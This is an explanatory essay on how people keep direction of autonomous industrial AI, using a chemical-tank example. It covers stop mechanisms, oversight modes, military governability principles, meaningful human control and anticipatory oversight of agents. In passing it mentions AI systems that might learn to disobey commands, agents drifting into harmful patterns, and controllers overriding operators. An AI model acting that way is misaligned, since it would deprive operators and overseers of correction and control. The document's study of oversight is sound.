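# Governability of autonomous industrial systems: how people keep direction of machines that run themselves

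## What an autonomous industrial system is and what governable means

An autonomous industrial system is a machine or group of machines that runs a physical process for long stretches without a person choosing each action. Examples include a chemical plant under a learning controller and a fleet of driverless trucks in a mine. Such a system is governable if the people entitled to direct it can set its limits, see what it is doing, correct or stop it in time, and answer for the result.

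Machinery has run itself in this sense for decades, under rules that engineers wrote and could read. Some of those rules now come from machine learning rather than from a person, and few people can read them. In research by the consultancy Deloitte, 5% of firms say that AI in physical equipment is transforming their operations today, and 41% expect it to do so within three years. Steve Yates, an American engineer, cites these figures in *The Engineer's Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article for the National Society of Professional Engineers.

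### The equipment in one plant

Operational technology is the engineering term for hardware and software that run physical processes, as distinct from the information technology used in offices. NIST, the US standards institute, applies the term to any system that detects or causes a direct change by monitoring or controlling devices, processes and events. This includes factory controls, building automation and transport systems.

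Most of this equipment depends on the feedback loop. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the two main international standards bodies, defines control as monitoring a system's output, comparing it with the expected output, and correcting any mismatch. A storage tank for a liquid chemical makes a simple case. Its level *h* changes at a rate that depends on the inflow, the outflow and the floor area *A*:

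rate of change of *h* = (inflow − outflow) / *A*

Suppose the floor area is 20 square metres and the target level is 3 metres. A simple controller measures the level and sets the inflow equal to the outflow plus 5 cubic metres per minute for every metre the level is below target. When the level is 20 centimetres low, the inflow exceeds the outflow by 1 cubic metre per minute, so the level starts to rise at 5 centimetres per minute. The rise slows as the level approaches the target.

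Such a loop usually runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that reads sensors, executes a fixed program and moves valves or pumps. The PLC also holds interlocks, which are rules that block an action under stated conditions. For example, an interlock can stop the inlet from opening while someone is cleaning the tank. Yates stresses that a PLC on a chemical reactor closes a valve on its own. A network may add monitoring or coordination, but the PLC keeps working if the network fails.

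The control room sits above the PLCs, and operators there watch screens, change targets and acknowledge alarms. The two main kinds of software behind the screens are supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) and distributed control systems (DCS). SCADA is used for equipment spread over a distance and DCS for process manufacturing, according to *OT Security Notes* (2026), a set of university lecture notes.

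A safety instrumented system is separate from these controls. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. On the tank, it might be a level switch at 4.5 metres with its own shut-off valve. If the liquid reaches the switch, the valve closes, whatever the PLC or the control room is doing.

Such a plant can use AI as an optimiser or as an agent. An AI optimiser computes better settings for variables that engineers have chosen, such as the inflow that will meet tomorrow's demand at the lowest pumping cost. An AI agent can do more. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, describes agents as software that processes data, makes decisions and initiates actions autonomously.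 An agent in the tank's plant might read stock levels, order a delivery and request a higher target level to make room for it.

CISA sorts plant equipment into levels using the Purdue Model, a standard scheme that runs from the physical process up to the business office. Here is the scheme with the tank's equipment filled in.

| Level | Typical equipment | In the tank's plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, pumps | Level gauge and inlet valve |
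| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | PLC that holds the inflow at the requested value |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Control room and AI controller |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Data archives, production management | Record of past levels and flows |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Ordering agent and the supplier's remote connection |

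The AI controller at level 2 is an optimiser that sets the inflow every minute, and the PLC moves the valve to match. An operator in the control room can watch the controller, change the target or switch to manual. The safety instrumented system enforces the 4.5-metre limit. The AI's supplier maintains it from another city and can send a new version of the model over the network.

This controller goes further than most uses in CISA's table, where predictive models mainly warn operators of faulty equipment, forecast maintenance or recommend actions, and a person then acts. The exception is at level 1, where some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models that balance loads or hold a known safe state. CISA places large language models mostly on the business networks, where they often work on data exported from the plant.

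Yates thinks the old arrangement remains sound when an AI optimises within limits enforced by PLC interlocks. He worries about AI whose decisions go beyond what the interlocks were designed to cover, and about farming, construction and mining, which never had an equivalent safety architecture. He does not count such cases, so his view of where the industry is heading is an experienced engineer's judgement.

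### Four ways to divide the work between operator and machine

The equipment does not determine how involved the operator is in each decision. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four modes of oversight for AI in critical infrastructure, meaning systems such as energy, water and transport that a society cannot do without.

In the fully automated mode, people take no part in routine operation, though the system stays within safety constraints and fallbacks that its designers set beforehand. Sharma and Pursiainen assign this mode to routine operation and to physical stabilisation at speeds no person can match, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds or stopping a cascade of electrical failures. They require the design itself to assure safety, because nobody will be there to catch an error.

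With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person supervises and can interrupt it, override it or take back control. This suits steady operation and predictive maintenance (replacing parts before they fail), where the process is stable enough to leave alone but the model may misread something physical. For example, residue on the tank's level gauge could make it read low, and the AI controller would keep filling the tank until the operator noticed that the readings were inconsistent.

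With a human in the loop, the system cannot proceed without that person's approval. Sharma and Pursiainen reserve this mode for decisions such as restoring service after a failure or reconfiguring a network, where an error could do major physical, social or environmental harm before anyone could correct it. Refilling the tank after a leak would be one such decision.

A human in command works at a greater distance, setting the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must call a person. The paper places this mode in crisis management and disaster recovery, where someone must weigh one harm against another and carry the political and legal responsibility. If a flood threatened the region, the person in command would decide whether the plant should keep supplying a waterworks or empty its tanks.

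Sharma and Pursiainen call the distinction between *on* and *in* the loop crucial. The difference is what happens when the operator does nothing, whether because they are busy, asleep or baffled. The machine's choice goes through if the operator is on the loop, but is blocked if the operator is in it.

A real plant will mix the modes, which the paper treats as ideal types that can run side by side or replace one another as conditions change. Inspection robots in the energy sector have a human on or in the loop, with a human in command during large outages. In hospitals the default is a human in the loop, because errors can kill. Space and other harsh environments have full automation or a human on the loop for routine work. The paper lists communication delays among the difficulties of these environments.

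Sharma and Pursiainen base these assignments on argument from law, technical standards and crisis research, and did not test them in a plant. Where they place the human in command is also a little odd. Someone has to set the tank's limits in normal operation as well as during a flood, so that role underlies the other modes all the time. A crisis may be the worst time to perform it. They write that stress and information overload narrow people's attention and make them less tolerant of complexity, just when events are also moving beyond the assumptions built into the AI. They conclude that operators need simulation training and exercises. The same point supports anticipatory oversight, in which people settle the rules, the limits and the conditions for calling a human before the system acts.

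### "Governable" as an official requirement

The official definitions of "governable" come from defence policy, but they apply to much more than weapons. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* recommended that the US Department of Defense make its AI responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The Board, a group of outside advisers led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, expected most of the department's autonomous systems to do work such as maintenance, supply and logistics.

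The Board defines a governable system as one that fulfils its intended function while being able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption. The system also allows for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if it shows unintended behaviour, escalatory or otherwise, after deployment. Harm includes damage to the department's own infrastructure, communications and ability to make decisions.

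The Board expected that AI systems would fail, sometimes in surprising ways, and that people could not always be in the loop because of the scale, speed and cost involved. It therefore wanted designers to list the possible failures and, where appropriate, to build systems that operators can isolate or safely interrupt. A system should also detect when it has left the conditions it was built for and then, depending on the case, call an operator or halt.

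The principle does not require an off switch that always works. In a footnote, the Board based this wording on several considerations together. It thought complete disabling was worth discussing, and it called concern about AI systems learning to disobey commands "not unreasonable". But the department might already use non-AI systems that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and a higher bar for AI "could constrain the Department".

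This argument from parity is only half convincing. A conventional weapon that nobody can recall at least behaves as its designers fixed it, whereas the worry in the footnote is about systems whose behaviour changes. Industry has a better reason not to insist on complete shutdown, because stopping can itself be dangerous. Cutting power to the cooling pump on a reacting vessel, for example, lets heat build up. ISO/IEC accordingly defines a safe state as one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A closed inlet is normally a safe state for the tank, but not if the unit upstream cannot stop producing and has nowhere else to send the liquid.

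The Pentagon adopted the principles in February 2020 with changes. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, a governable system can detect and avoid "unintended consequences", a broader phrase than the Board's "harm or disruption", and the department can disengage or deactivate it if it shows unintended behaviour. The adopted text omits the words "human or automated", so it no longer specifies whether a machine may do the disengaging. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*.

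PBS quoted Shanahan's explanation that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system. He defended the breadth of the principles as a way to avoid tying soldiers to specific restrictions that technology would make outdated. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, feared that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and objected in particular to how loosely the word "appropriate" could be interpreted.

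That word does not occur in the Pentagon's definition of governable, but it does occur in the version that NATO, the Western military alliance, endorsed in 2021. NATO's "governability" calls for "appropriate" interaction between people and machines. It must also be possible to notice and prevent effects that nobody intended, and to take steps if a system misbehaves, for instance by disengaging it or switching it off. Leaving the choice of steps open fits industrial practice better, since the right step may be to slow a process or hand it to a person, but it also gives a designer more room to claim compliance.

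It is unclear how far the American principles shape actual projects. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the US Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, traces their use through a 2021 memorandum that set out six "tenets" for putting them into practice. The review's director, Alissa Czyz, told NPR that the memorandum is not a department instruction (*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Of ten officials on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use.

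Ten projects out of more than 300, some of them at an early stage, are too few to establish a reliable rate. The answers on monitoring still matter, because an off switch is little use if nobody is watching for the behaviour it is meant to stop. GAO also reports that a January 2026 strategy calls for AI models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The dispute there is over who may set a system's limits, and the same issue arises in any civilian plant that runs on a supplier's model.

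### Safety, controllability and company policy

Governability overlaps with three other things that a plant's owner may already have. The first is safety, which CISA uses to mean functional safety, the prevention of physical harm to people and property by systems that control physical processes. The tank would be safe in this sense but barely governable if the safety instrumented system stopped every overflow while nobody on site could change the AI controller's settings or find out why it had chosen them. A governable tank could still be unsafe if a manager with full authority and perfect information raised the limits too far.

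Controllability is closer to governability. ISO/IEC defines it as the property of an AI system that allows a controller, either an authorised human or another external agent, to intervene in how the system functions. The system has to represent its state to the controller well enough for control to be possible, and it has to accept and execute the controller's instructions so that its state changes. The specification calls controllability "a technical prerequisite of human oversight" and also covers how control passes from one controller to another.

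It is only a prerequisite. The specification deliberately makes no assumption about who or what is in charge, so the tank's AI controller would meet both conditions even if only the remote supplier could see its state and send it instructions. The operator, who would be standing nearest to a spill, would have no say. Governability also concerns whose instructions count and who is accountable afterwards.

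By governance, Yates means the operational system that constrains what an AI may decide, enforces the constraints "whether or not a human is watching", logs each decision with its reasons, and supplies verifiable evidence afterwards. He excludes a company's AI policy, with its ethics board, approval procedure for new projects and statement of values. Embedded governance consists of rules that a system's own hardware and software enforce while it runs. For example, a rule in the PLC that rejects any inflow above a set figure can close a valve, which a written policy that AI must never endanger staff cannot do.

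Yates adds that governance should keep working when the network connection drops, a test he thinks many current products fail. They run the AI model on site but enforce the rules and log decisions in the cloud. If the connection drops, the model keeps making decisions that are neither checked against the rules nor logged.

### The working definition

A system is governable if authorised people can set its limits, observe it, correct or stop it in time, and account for what it did. Yates's definition is strong on limits and evidence but doesn't explicitly include a person who intervenes. The defence definitions are strong on intervention, though they leave accountability to separate principles. The working definition needs all four parts, and an engineer can check each one on the tank.

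Setting limits means fixing the operating envelope, the range of conditions within which the system may act. For the tank, the envelope could be a level between 1 and 4 metres and a maximum inflow. Plant staff must know which person may change those figures, and the AI controller must be unable to change them.

To observe the system, the operator needs to see the level, the inflow the AI has requested, and a clear sign of whether the AI or a person is in control. A second gauge also helps, because an operator who sees only the AI's data will be misled by the same errors.

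Whether a correction comes in time depends partly on how fast the process moves. Suppose an alarm sounds when the level in a tank reaches 4 metres, and the safety instrumented system trips at 4.5. If the inflow exceeds the outflow by 1 cubic metre per minute, the operator has ten minutes to act before the trip. If the excess is 2 cubic metres per minute, the operator has five. An operator who needs seven minutes to notice, understand and act can direct the plant only in the first case, even though the screens and stop button are the same in both. Capping the inflow would therefore help this operator more than improving the stop button.

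Answering for the result requires both records and a responsible person. Yates wants a system to be able to prove what it decided, under which constraints, with what data and model, and on whose authority. If the supplier changed the model overnight and the tank tripped in the morning, such a record would show which version set the inflow and who had approved it. Someone must then answer for that approval. The philosophical standard of meaningful human control also requires that the machine's behaviour be traceable to a person who understood it.

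## When human direction is more than nominal

### The responsibility gap

A plant can record who approved a controller even when nobody controlled what the controller did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, attributed this problem to machines that learn while they work.

He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. To have control, they must know the relevant facts, be free to decide and have alternatives to choose from. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who has that control. It describes what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle was defective and exploded.

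No manual can set out the behaviour of a machine that changes its own rules in use. Matthias imagines a learning elevator that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. But the elevator learns by trial and error, so errors are part of how it works, and nobody could have predicted this one. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to assume responsibility for them. He does not expect society to give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

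Matthias's argument fits the tank's AI controller best if the controller keeps learning in service. If the supplier freezes each version and the plant tests it before use, engineers can at least examine a fixed system, although they can find out what a neural network has learned only from its responses to test cases. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warning of its dangers, but he sets this aside as a different point. Someone also chose to put a learning controller on a chemical tank, and that decision seems to be the main issue when the equipment can injure people.

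Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. Veluwenkamp (2022) replies in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that even if these philosophers are right, designers must still make sure that the correct person has the kind of control that responsibility requires.

### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that it still has no universally accepted definition. The influential *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that having a person in the loop is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on helps to cause the outcome, but may have neither the information nor the options to direct it. The paper proposes two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

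Tracking means that the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The "system" here includes people and procedures as well as software. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would happen if things were different. Applied to an action, it has two parts:

- If there were a relevant reason for the action, the system would take it.
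- If there were no such reason, the system would not.

Both must hold over a wide range of circumstances, including ones that have not yet occurred. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies almost perfectly. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the classifier had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong property even when its answers were right.

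Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The person need not be present at the critical moment. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

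A stop button does not guarantee tracking. Suppose the tank stands inside a bund, a low wall that would contain a spill, and a repair crew sometimes works there. While anyone is inside, the plant has a strong reason to keep the level low. During six months of trials, the AI controller kept it low whenever a crew was in the bund, but only because the crews always came on weekday mornings, when electricity was expensive and the controller was saving on pumping. Then a crew goes in for an urgent repair on a Sunday night, when electricity is cheap, and the controller fills the tank to 3.9 metres.

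The operator has a working stop button but does not press it, because the level is below the 4-metre alarm and the maintenance office never told her that the crew was in the bund. Nothing spills, and the log records nothing unusual. Tracking has still failed, because the controller would have done the same thing if the bund had been empty, and nobody was in a position to correct it. A phone call to the operator could have fixed this, because the plant as a whole would then have responded to the crew's presence through her.

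In a better arrangement, nobody needs to intervene. Before the controller enters service, a process engineer connects it to the maintenance office's permit system. An open permit for the bund lowers the maximum tank level to 2 metres, and the bund gate stays locked until the tank is down to that level. Lowering the level from 3 metres to 2 requires removing 20 cubic metres, which takes twenty minutes if the outflow exceeds the inflow by 1 cubic metre per minute. The engineer tests the arrangement at different hours and electricity prices, and with residue on the gauge. She knows where the controller performs badly, has approved it in her own name, and expects the crew and the town to demand an explanation from her if anything goes wrong.

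When the permit opens on the Sunday night, the level falls and the gate unlocks while the operator just watches. Tracking holds because the tank would have filled if there had been no crew, and tracing holds because of the engineer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control in the morally relevant sense doesn't require a person to be close to the action in space or time. They also allow designers to change the surroundings instead of the machine, as the locked gate does here and as separate lanes would for automated cars that cannot cope with cyclists.

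Tracing can fail even when several conscientious people build and use a system, if none of them both understands it and accepts responsibility for it. In a military example from the same paper, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, an industrial supplier's staff might know that a model copes badly with a dirty gauge, while the plant manager who signed for it thinks it copes well.

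### Proximal and distal reasons

An action usually has many reasons behind it. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange these reasons on a scale by how closely they bear on what the system does. In their example, quoted by Veluwenkamp, a car steers right. The driver's intention to steer right is a proximal reason, close to the action in time and simple in content. Her plans to get home safely and to be rested for work the next day are distal reasons, which are broader and further removed from the steering.

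The scale addresses a weakness in ordinary engineering ideas of control. In a standard model of driving, a car could count as being under human control merely because it goes where the driver told it to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object that the driver might be holding "very loose reins", with no understanding of how the car carries out her plan.

The opposite failure matters more in a plant. A controller can follow an operator's instruction, which is a proximal reason, and still act against the distal reasons for controlling the plant, which include protecting the equipment and the neighbours. For example, an operator asks for a lower inflow, and the controller obeys at once by slamming the valve shut. This sends a pressure wave through the pipe, and the unit upstream has to vent its surplus over the town.

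Such failures can also build up from individually harmless actions. A controller that sets the inflow every minute does so 1,440 times a day. Each setting may be within limits while together they wear out the valve, and an operator who checked them one by one would find nothing wrong.

Many distal reasons belong to people who never enter the control room. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio count designers, policymakers and society at large among a system's possible controllers, if the system responds to their plans and norms. A plant could therefore become more automated and come more fully under human control at the same time. They also treat tracking and tracing as matters of degree, which suits engineering better than classifying a system as either controlled or uncontrolled.

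### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) tried to bring the philosophy closer to design in *Meaningful human control*, which proposes four properties that a system of people and AI should have.

The system needs an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and the AI must stay inside it. Carmakers already specify an operational design domain, the conditions in which an automated car can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the conditions in which a system ought to operate. For example, the tank's controller can fill to 4 metres at any hour, but ought not to while people are in the bund. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues expect the moral boundary to stay blurred, so people must remain able to decide when to depart from it.

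People and AI also need *compatible representations* of the task, of each other's limits and of who is in control. A car becomes dangerous if the driver believes the software is steering when it has left the steering to the driver. At the tank, the controller needs data about open permits, and the operator needs to know that the controller relies on a gauge that gets dirty.

The third property concerns *ability and authority*. Nobody should have more authority than they have ability to use, or more responsibility than authority:

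ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The operator has a stop button and the authority to use it, but she cannot prevent the trip when she needs seven minutes and has only five. Unless the plant gives her more time, it cannot fairly make her responsible for preventing the trip. That responsibility then belongs to whoever set the maximum inflow.

Finally, there must be *explicit links* between the AI's actions and the decisions of people who know they are responsible. The forward link is that a person making a morally significant decision knows they are responsible for what the AI will do as a result. The backward link lets an investigator trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. A good log provides only the backward link. If an engineer approves fifty updates in an afternoon without thinking about any of them, the log still records who approved each one.

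Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues developed these properties through structured brainstorming across several disciplines and illustrated them with automated cars and AI-based hiring, but did not test them on a working system. They consider all four necessary but not jointly sufficient, and they leave open how much of each is enough. The inequality is probably the most valuable part for industrial use, because an engineer can give both sides a value in minutes.

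### Directing an agent before it acts

People exercised most of their control over the tank that Sunday night before anyone entered the bund. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory of this kind of direction for AI agents. An agent takes so many small actions that approving each one defeats the purpose of having an agent, but reviewing the overall pattern afterwards may be too late to prevent harm. People also become less vigilant when they watch automation for long.

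Their own example is an agent that manages a research-group leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for every meeting it declines, yet over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who need supervision. The plant's ordering agent could go wrong in the same way. It might book the cheapest delivery each time, and after a month most of the tankers would be passing the school just as lessons end.

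Baum and colleagues want the person in charge, whom they call the principal, to write a *normative agenda* beforehand. It has four kinds of content, which for the ordering agent might look like this:

- **Purposes:** keep three days' supply for the waterworks, and put supply before cost.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** buy only from two approved suppliers, never request a target level above 3.5 metres, and never alter the operating envelope.
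- **Considerations**, which the agent weighs where the rules do not settle a case: spare the town heavy traffic.
- **Escalation triggers:** call a person if the two level gauges disagree, or if weekly deliveries rise by a third.

The triggers bring live intervention back in, since anticipatory oversight complements it and does not replace it.

The work then goes through three phases. In *specification*, the principal writes the agenda and may test drafts in simulation. During *runtime*, the agent acts, while its training, restrictions inside its software and external monitors hold it to the agenda. Without such enforcement, the agenda is only a statement of intent. In *inspection*, the principal checks the record for patterns as well as single errors, and revises the agenda. Here the plant manager would notice the tankers outside the school and discover a commitment she had never written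 down. The record must be short and clear enough for her to read, which a million machine-readable justifications would not be, even if every one were correct.

If someone is hurt even though the agenda was sensible and the inspections were diligent, there may be nobody to hold responsible on Matthias's view. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal still has *strict moral answerability*, an obligation to explain and justify herself to the people whose interests the agenda should have protected. "Strict" means regardless of fault, as it does in law. She may show that the agenda was right, or admit a gap in it that she could not reasonably have known about. She becomes open to blame only if neither answer succeeds.

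The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people cannot be answerable for a harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Baum and colleagues reply that the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm, and another each time she revised the agenda.

This reply closes part of the gap. Matthias notes that holding people responsible can mean either that they should be able to explain themselves or that they are fair targets for reactions such as resentment and praise. Strict answerability ensures that someone owes an explanation, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves resentment. Baum and colleagues leave who pays compensation as a separate question.

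They identify four points at which the process can fail. The ordering agent shows how they differ.

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The manager leaves traffic out of the agenda | The manager |
| Translation | The agenda covers traffic, but the software cannot represent it or never receives the revision | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction and books the tankers anyway | The provider |
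| Inspection | Nobody checks the deliveries against the agenda | The manager if she skipped the check, the provider if the software made it impossible |

One accident can involve several of these failures. Baum and colleagues argue that "responsibility is not a pie", so the manager and the provider can each be fully responsible. This is useful in a plant, where the owner and the supplier might otherwise blame each other.

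The theory covers only a single human principal, which seriously limits its use in industry. It does not yet extend to several principals, to agents that negotiate with one another, or to an institution acting as principal, such as a chemical company. Treating the plant manager as the principal simplifies the real situation a good deal.

Baum and colleagues also think that today's agents do not meet their requirements for oversight in any demanding sense. If high-risk agents need such oversight and the technology cannot support it, they would postpone deployment. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, but doing so is easy for the tank, because a PLC with a fixed rule can hold the level without AI.

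### Objections

Veluwenkamp finds an ambiguity in the word "reasons". A *motivating* reason is the belief and desire on which a person acts, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who carries an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has only a motivating reason. If residue makes the gauge read low, the operator believes the tank needs filling and asks for more inflow. A controller that tracks her motivating reason will overfill the tank and could flood the bund.

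Veluwenkamp concludes that meaningful control requires a system to track normative reasons. The theories of responsibility behind the idea of meaningful control support his conclusion. Under these theories, people are not in control when manipulation has cut them off from the good reasons in their situation, even though their own beliefs and desires still cause their actions.

He is right about the standard, but using it as a design instruction is risky. A controller built to put the facts ahead of the operator's requests might override her whenever its software produced a different result, and the sensors that supply those facts can also be wrong. A plant can reduce the risk by having people decide in advance which facts should override a request. The separate level switch at 4.5 metres already works this way.

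Veluwenkamp's argument leads to a further difficulty. A danger to the town is arguably a reason for anybody to act, so a system that responds to it does not respond to any one person's reasons. We then cannot use tracking to identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that such reasons enter the agenda through someone's role. Everyone has a reason to protect the town, but doing so is part of the plant manager's job. This answer works where roles are clear, but the role then identifies the responsible person and tracking adds little. Baum and colleagues accept that their account applies only where someone holds such a role.

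Moral luck raises a question of fairness. Two managers write equally careful agendas for identical tanks, and a rare combination of faults causes a spill at only one of them. Only the manager whose tank spilled must face the town. Baum and colleagues reply that both are answerable for how they ran their systems, whatever happened. The unlucky manager can show that she could not have anticipated the faults, and any role involves some luck. This protects her from unfair blame, but she still bears more of the burden, since people mostly ask questions after a spill. Inspecting near misses would help, because the lucky manager would then have to explain herself too.

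A more practical worry is that agendas, logs and review meetings can create an illusion of control, because they look like human direction whether or not they change what the machine does. They may even weaken oversight, since a complete file can reassure a manager or regulator who would otherwise have kept asking questions.

In interviews with 99 Tesla drivers, feeling safe was poor evidence that the car was tracking the driver's reasons. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched the transcripts for passages in which drivers described a manoeuvre and how they felt about it. Drivers called the car's braking safe in 26 passages, and in seven of those the car had not braked as they wanted. Some felt safe because they could take over quickly. One kept a foot almost always on the accelerator to override sudden braking. That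 driver had some real control, so the study does not prove that drivers' reassurance was an illusion. The participants were also recruited through social media and may be unusually keen on the technology.

Baum and colleagues reply that a genuine agenda states reasons, that genuine inspection involves looking for patterns, and that the principal must answer however good the paperwork is. They admit that this makes it possible to identify the illusion but does not prevent it. The reply is weak on its own because it depends on somebody looking for the illusion. The definition of tracking suggests changing a reason and watching what happens, which is a better reply. The plant could open a dummy permit for the bund at an unannounced hour. If the level does not change, the documents describe control that does not exist. This test works only for reasons that somebody has thought of.

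The hardest objection concerns whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human and relevant, and they accept that a system under meaningful control may pursue bad ends. Their example is a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Suppose the plant's owner wants the tank full so that he never misses a delivery. A maintenance worker wants it low whenever anyone is in the bund, and a neighbour wants less of the chemical stored there at any time. Whatever the setting, the system tracks somebody's reasons and disregards somebody else's, so calling the tank "under meaningful human control" may mean only that it is run the way the owner wants.

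None of the replies resolves this. The proximity scale sorts reasons by their distance from the action, not by their importance, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio grant that designers must still make moral choices. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues call for an inclusive process when people specify the moral domain, but including the neighbour does not settle what to do if she and the owner still disagree. Baum and colleagues would let affected people demand an answer from the principal, but concede that software cannot give those people the recognised standing or the resources to do so. These proposals would let the worker and the neighbour argue their case openly, but settling the disagreement takes someone with a recognised right to decide, and a theory of control cannot identify that person.

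## Who holds authority over an industrial system

Authority is the recognised right to make or change a given decision about a system. Every plant divides it somehow among staff, suppliers and machines. If a plant has not written down how it divides authority, people find out when two of them disagree.

### Authority, ability, responsibility and control

Human-factors engineers separate four things that ordinary speech runs together. For the operator on the tank's night shift, they are:

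- *Ability*: the means to notice a problem, choose a response and carry it out. This includes skill, but also time, tools and staff.
- *Authority*: what the plant allows her to do.
- *Control*: her actual influence on the tank, which keeps it in the state she wants or brings it there.
- *Responsibility*: a duty she has before the event, and an account she must give after it.

An operator with the ability and authority to control a process can do so and is permitted to, but she may still not be paying attention. Responsibility is supposed to give her a motive to act. Managers tell her beforehand that the level in a tank is her job so that she will act when it rises.

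Responsibility gives people a reason to act, but this doesn't help if they are unable to. Suppose the procedures make the operator responsible for the level in a tank, but only the supplier can change the AI controller's settings, and switching to manual requires the supplier's password. As the tank fills, she can only phone the supplier. This arrangement violates the rule ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility. The plant can comply by giving her the password and the training to use it, or by making the supplier responsible.

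Authority also has two levels: the right to run the tank and the right to decide who runs it. An operator who may switch to manual control at any time holds the second right even while the AI sets the inflow.

Designers sometimes break the rule on purpose. In HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars, the car could take over in emergencies that left the driver too little time to react. The driver could still override the car, because the law at the time required that drivers always be able to do so.

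### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator nearest to an automated system's accident to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame for a failure that he or she had little power to control, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of her cases is the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. At four in the morning, workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the plant's feedwater, which helps carry heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened, both as designed. Then the valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed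 the mistake.

No instrument directly showed the operators how much cooling water remained. They inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off pumps that had started automatically, and over a third of the core melted.

Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident without human failures. Elish points to people further from the controls, including the control room's designers and the managers who had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running.

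The operators had the authority to switch off the pumps, and they used it. The journalist Mike Gray later said that the plant would have saved itself if they had left the pumps alone. They lacked the ability to use their authority well because they did not know the water level. More authority would not have solved that problem, though a gauge showing the water level might have.

Elish accepts that blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the story became public, months of inquiry had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish studies public blame rather than legal liability, and she draws on a few famous accidents, which show that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

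### Seven decisions that need an owner

A plant can prevent some of this by writing down who makes each decision. The decisions need to be listed separately because the person who should set the tank's production goals may be the wrong one to set its safety limits. The table below shows one reasonable allocation for the tank.

| Decision | Example | Who may propose it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
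| Setting goals | How much stock to hold for the waterworks | Shift supervisor | Site manager |
| Setting limits | Level between 1 and 4 metres, maximum inflow | Site manager or supplier | Process engineer |
| Approving an exceptional action | Filling to 4.2 metres for one night | Operator | Shift supervisor, within a margin the process engineer has fixed |
| Stopping | Closing the inlet | Nobody needs to | Operator at any time, and the machine at 4.5 metres |
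| Restarting | Reopening the inlet after a trip | Operator | Shift supervisor |
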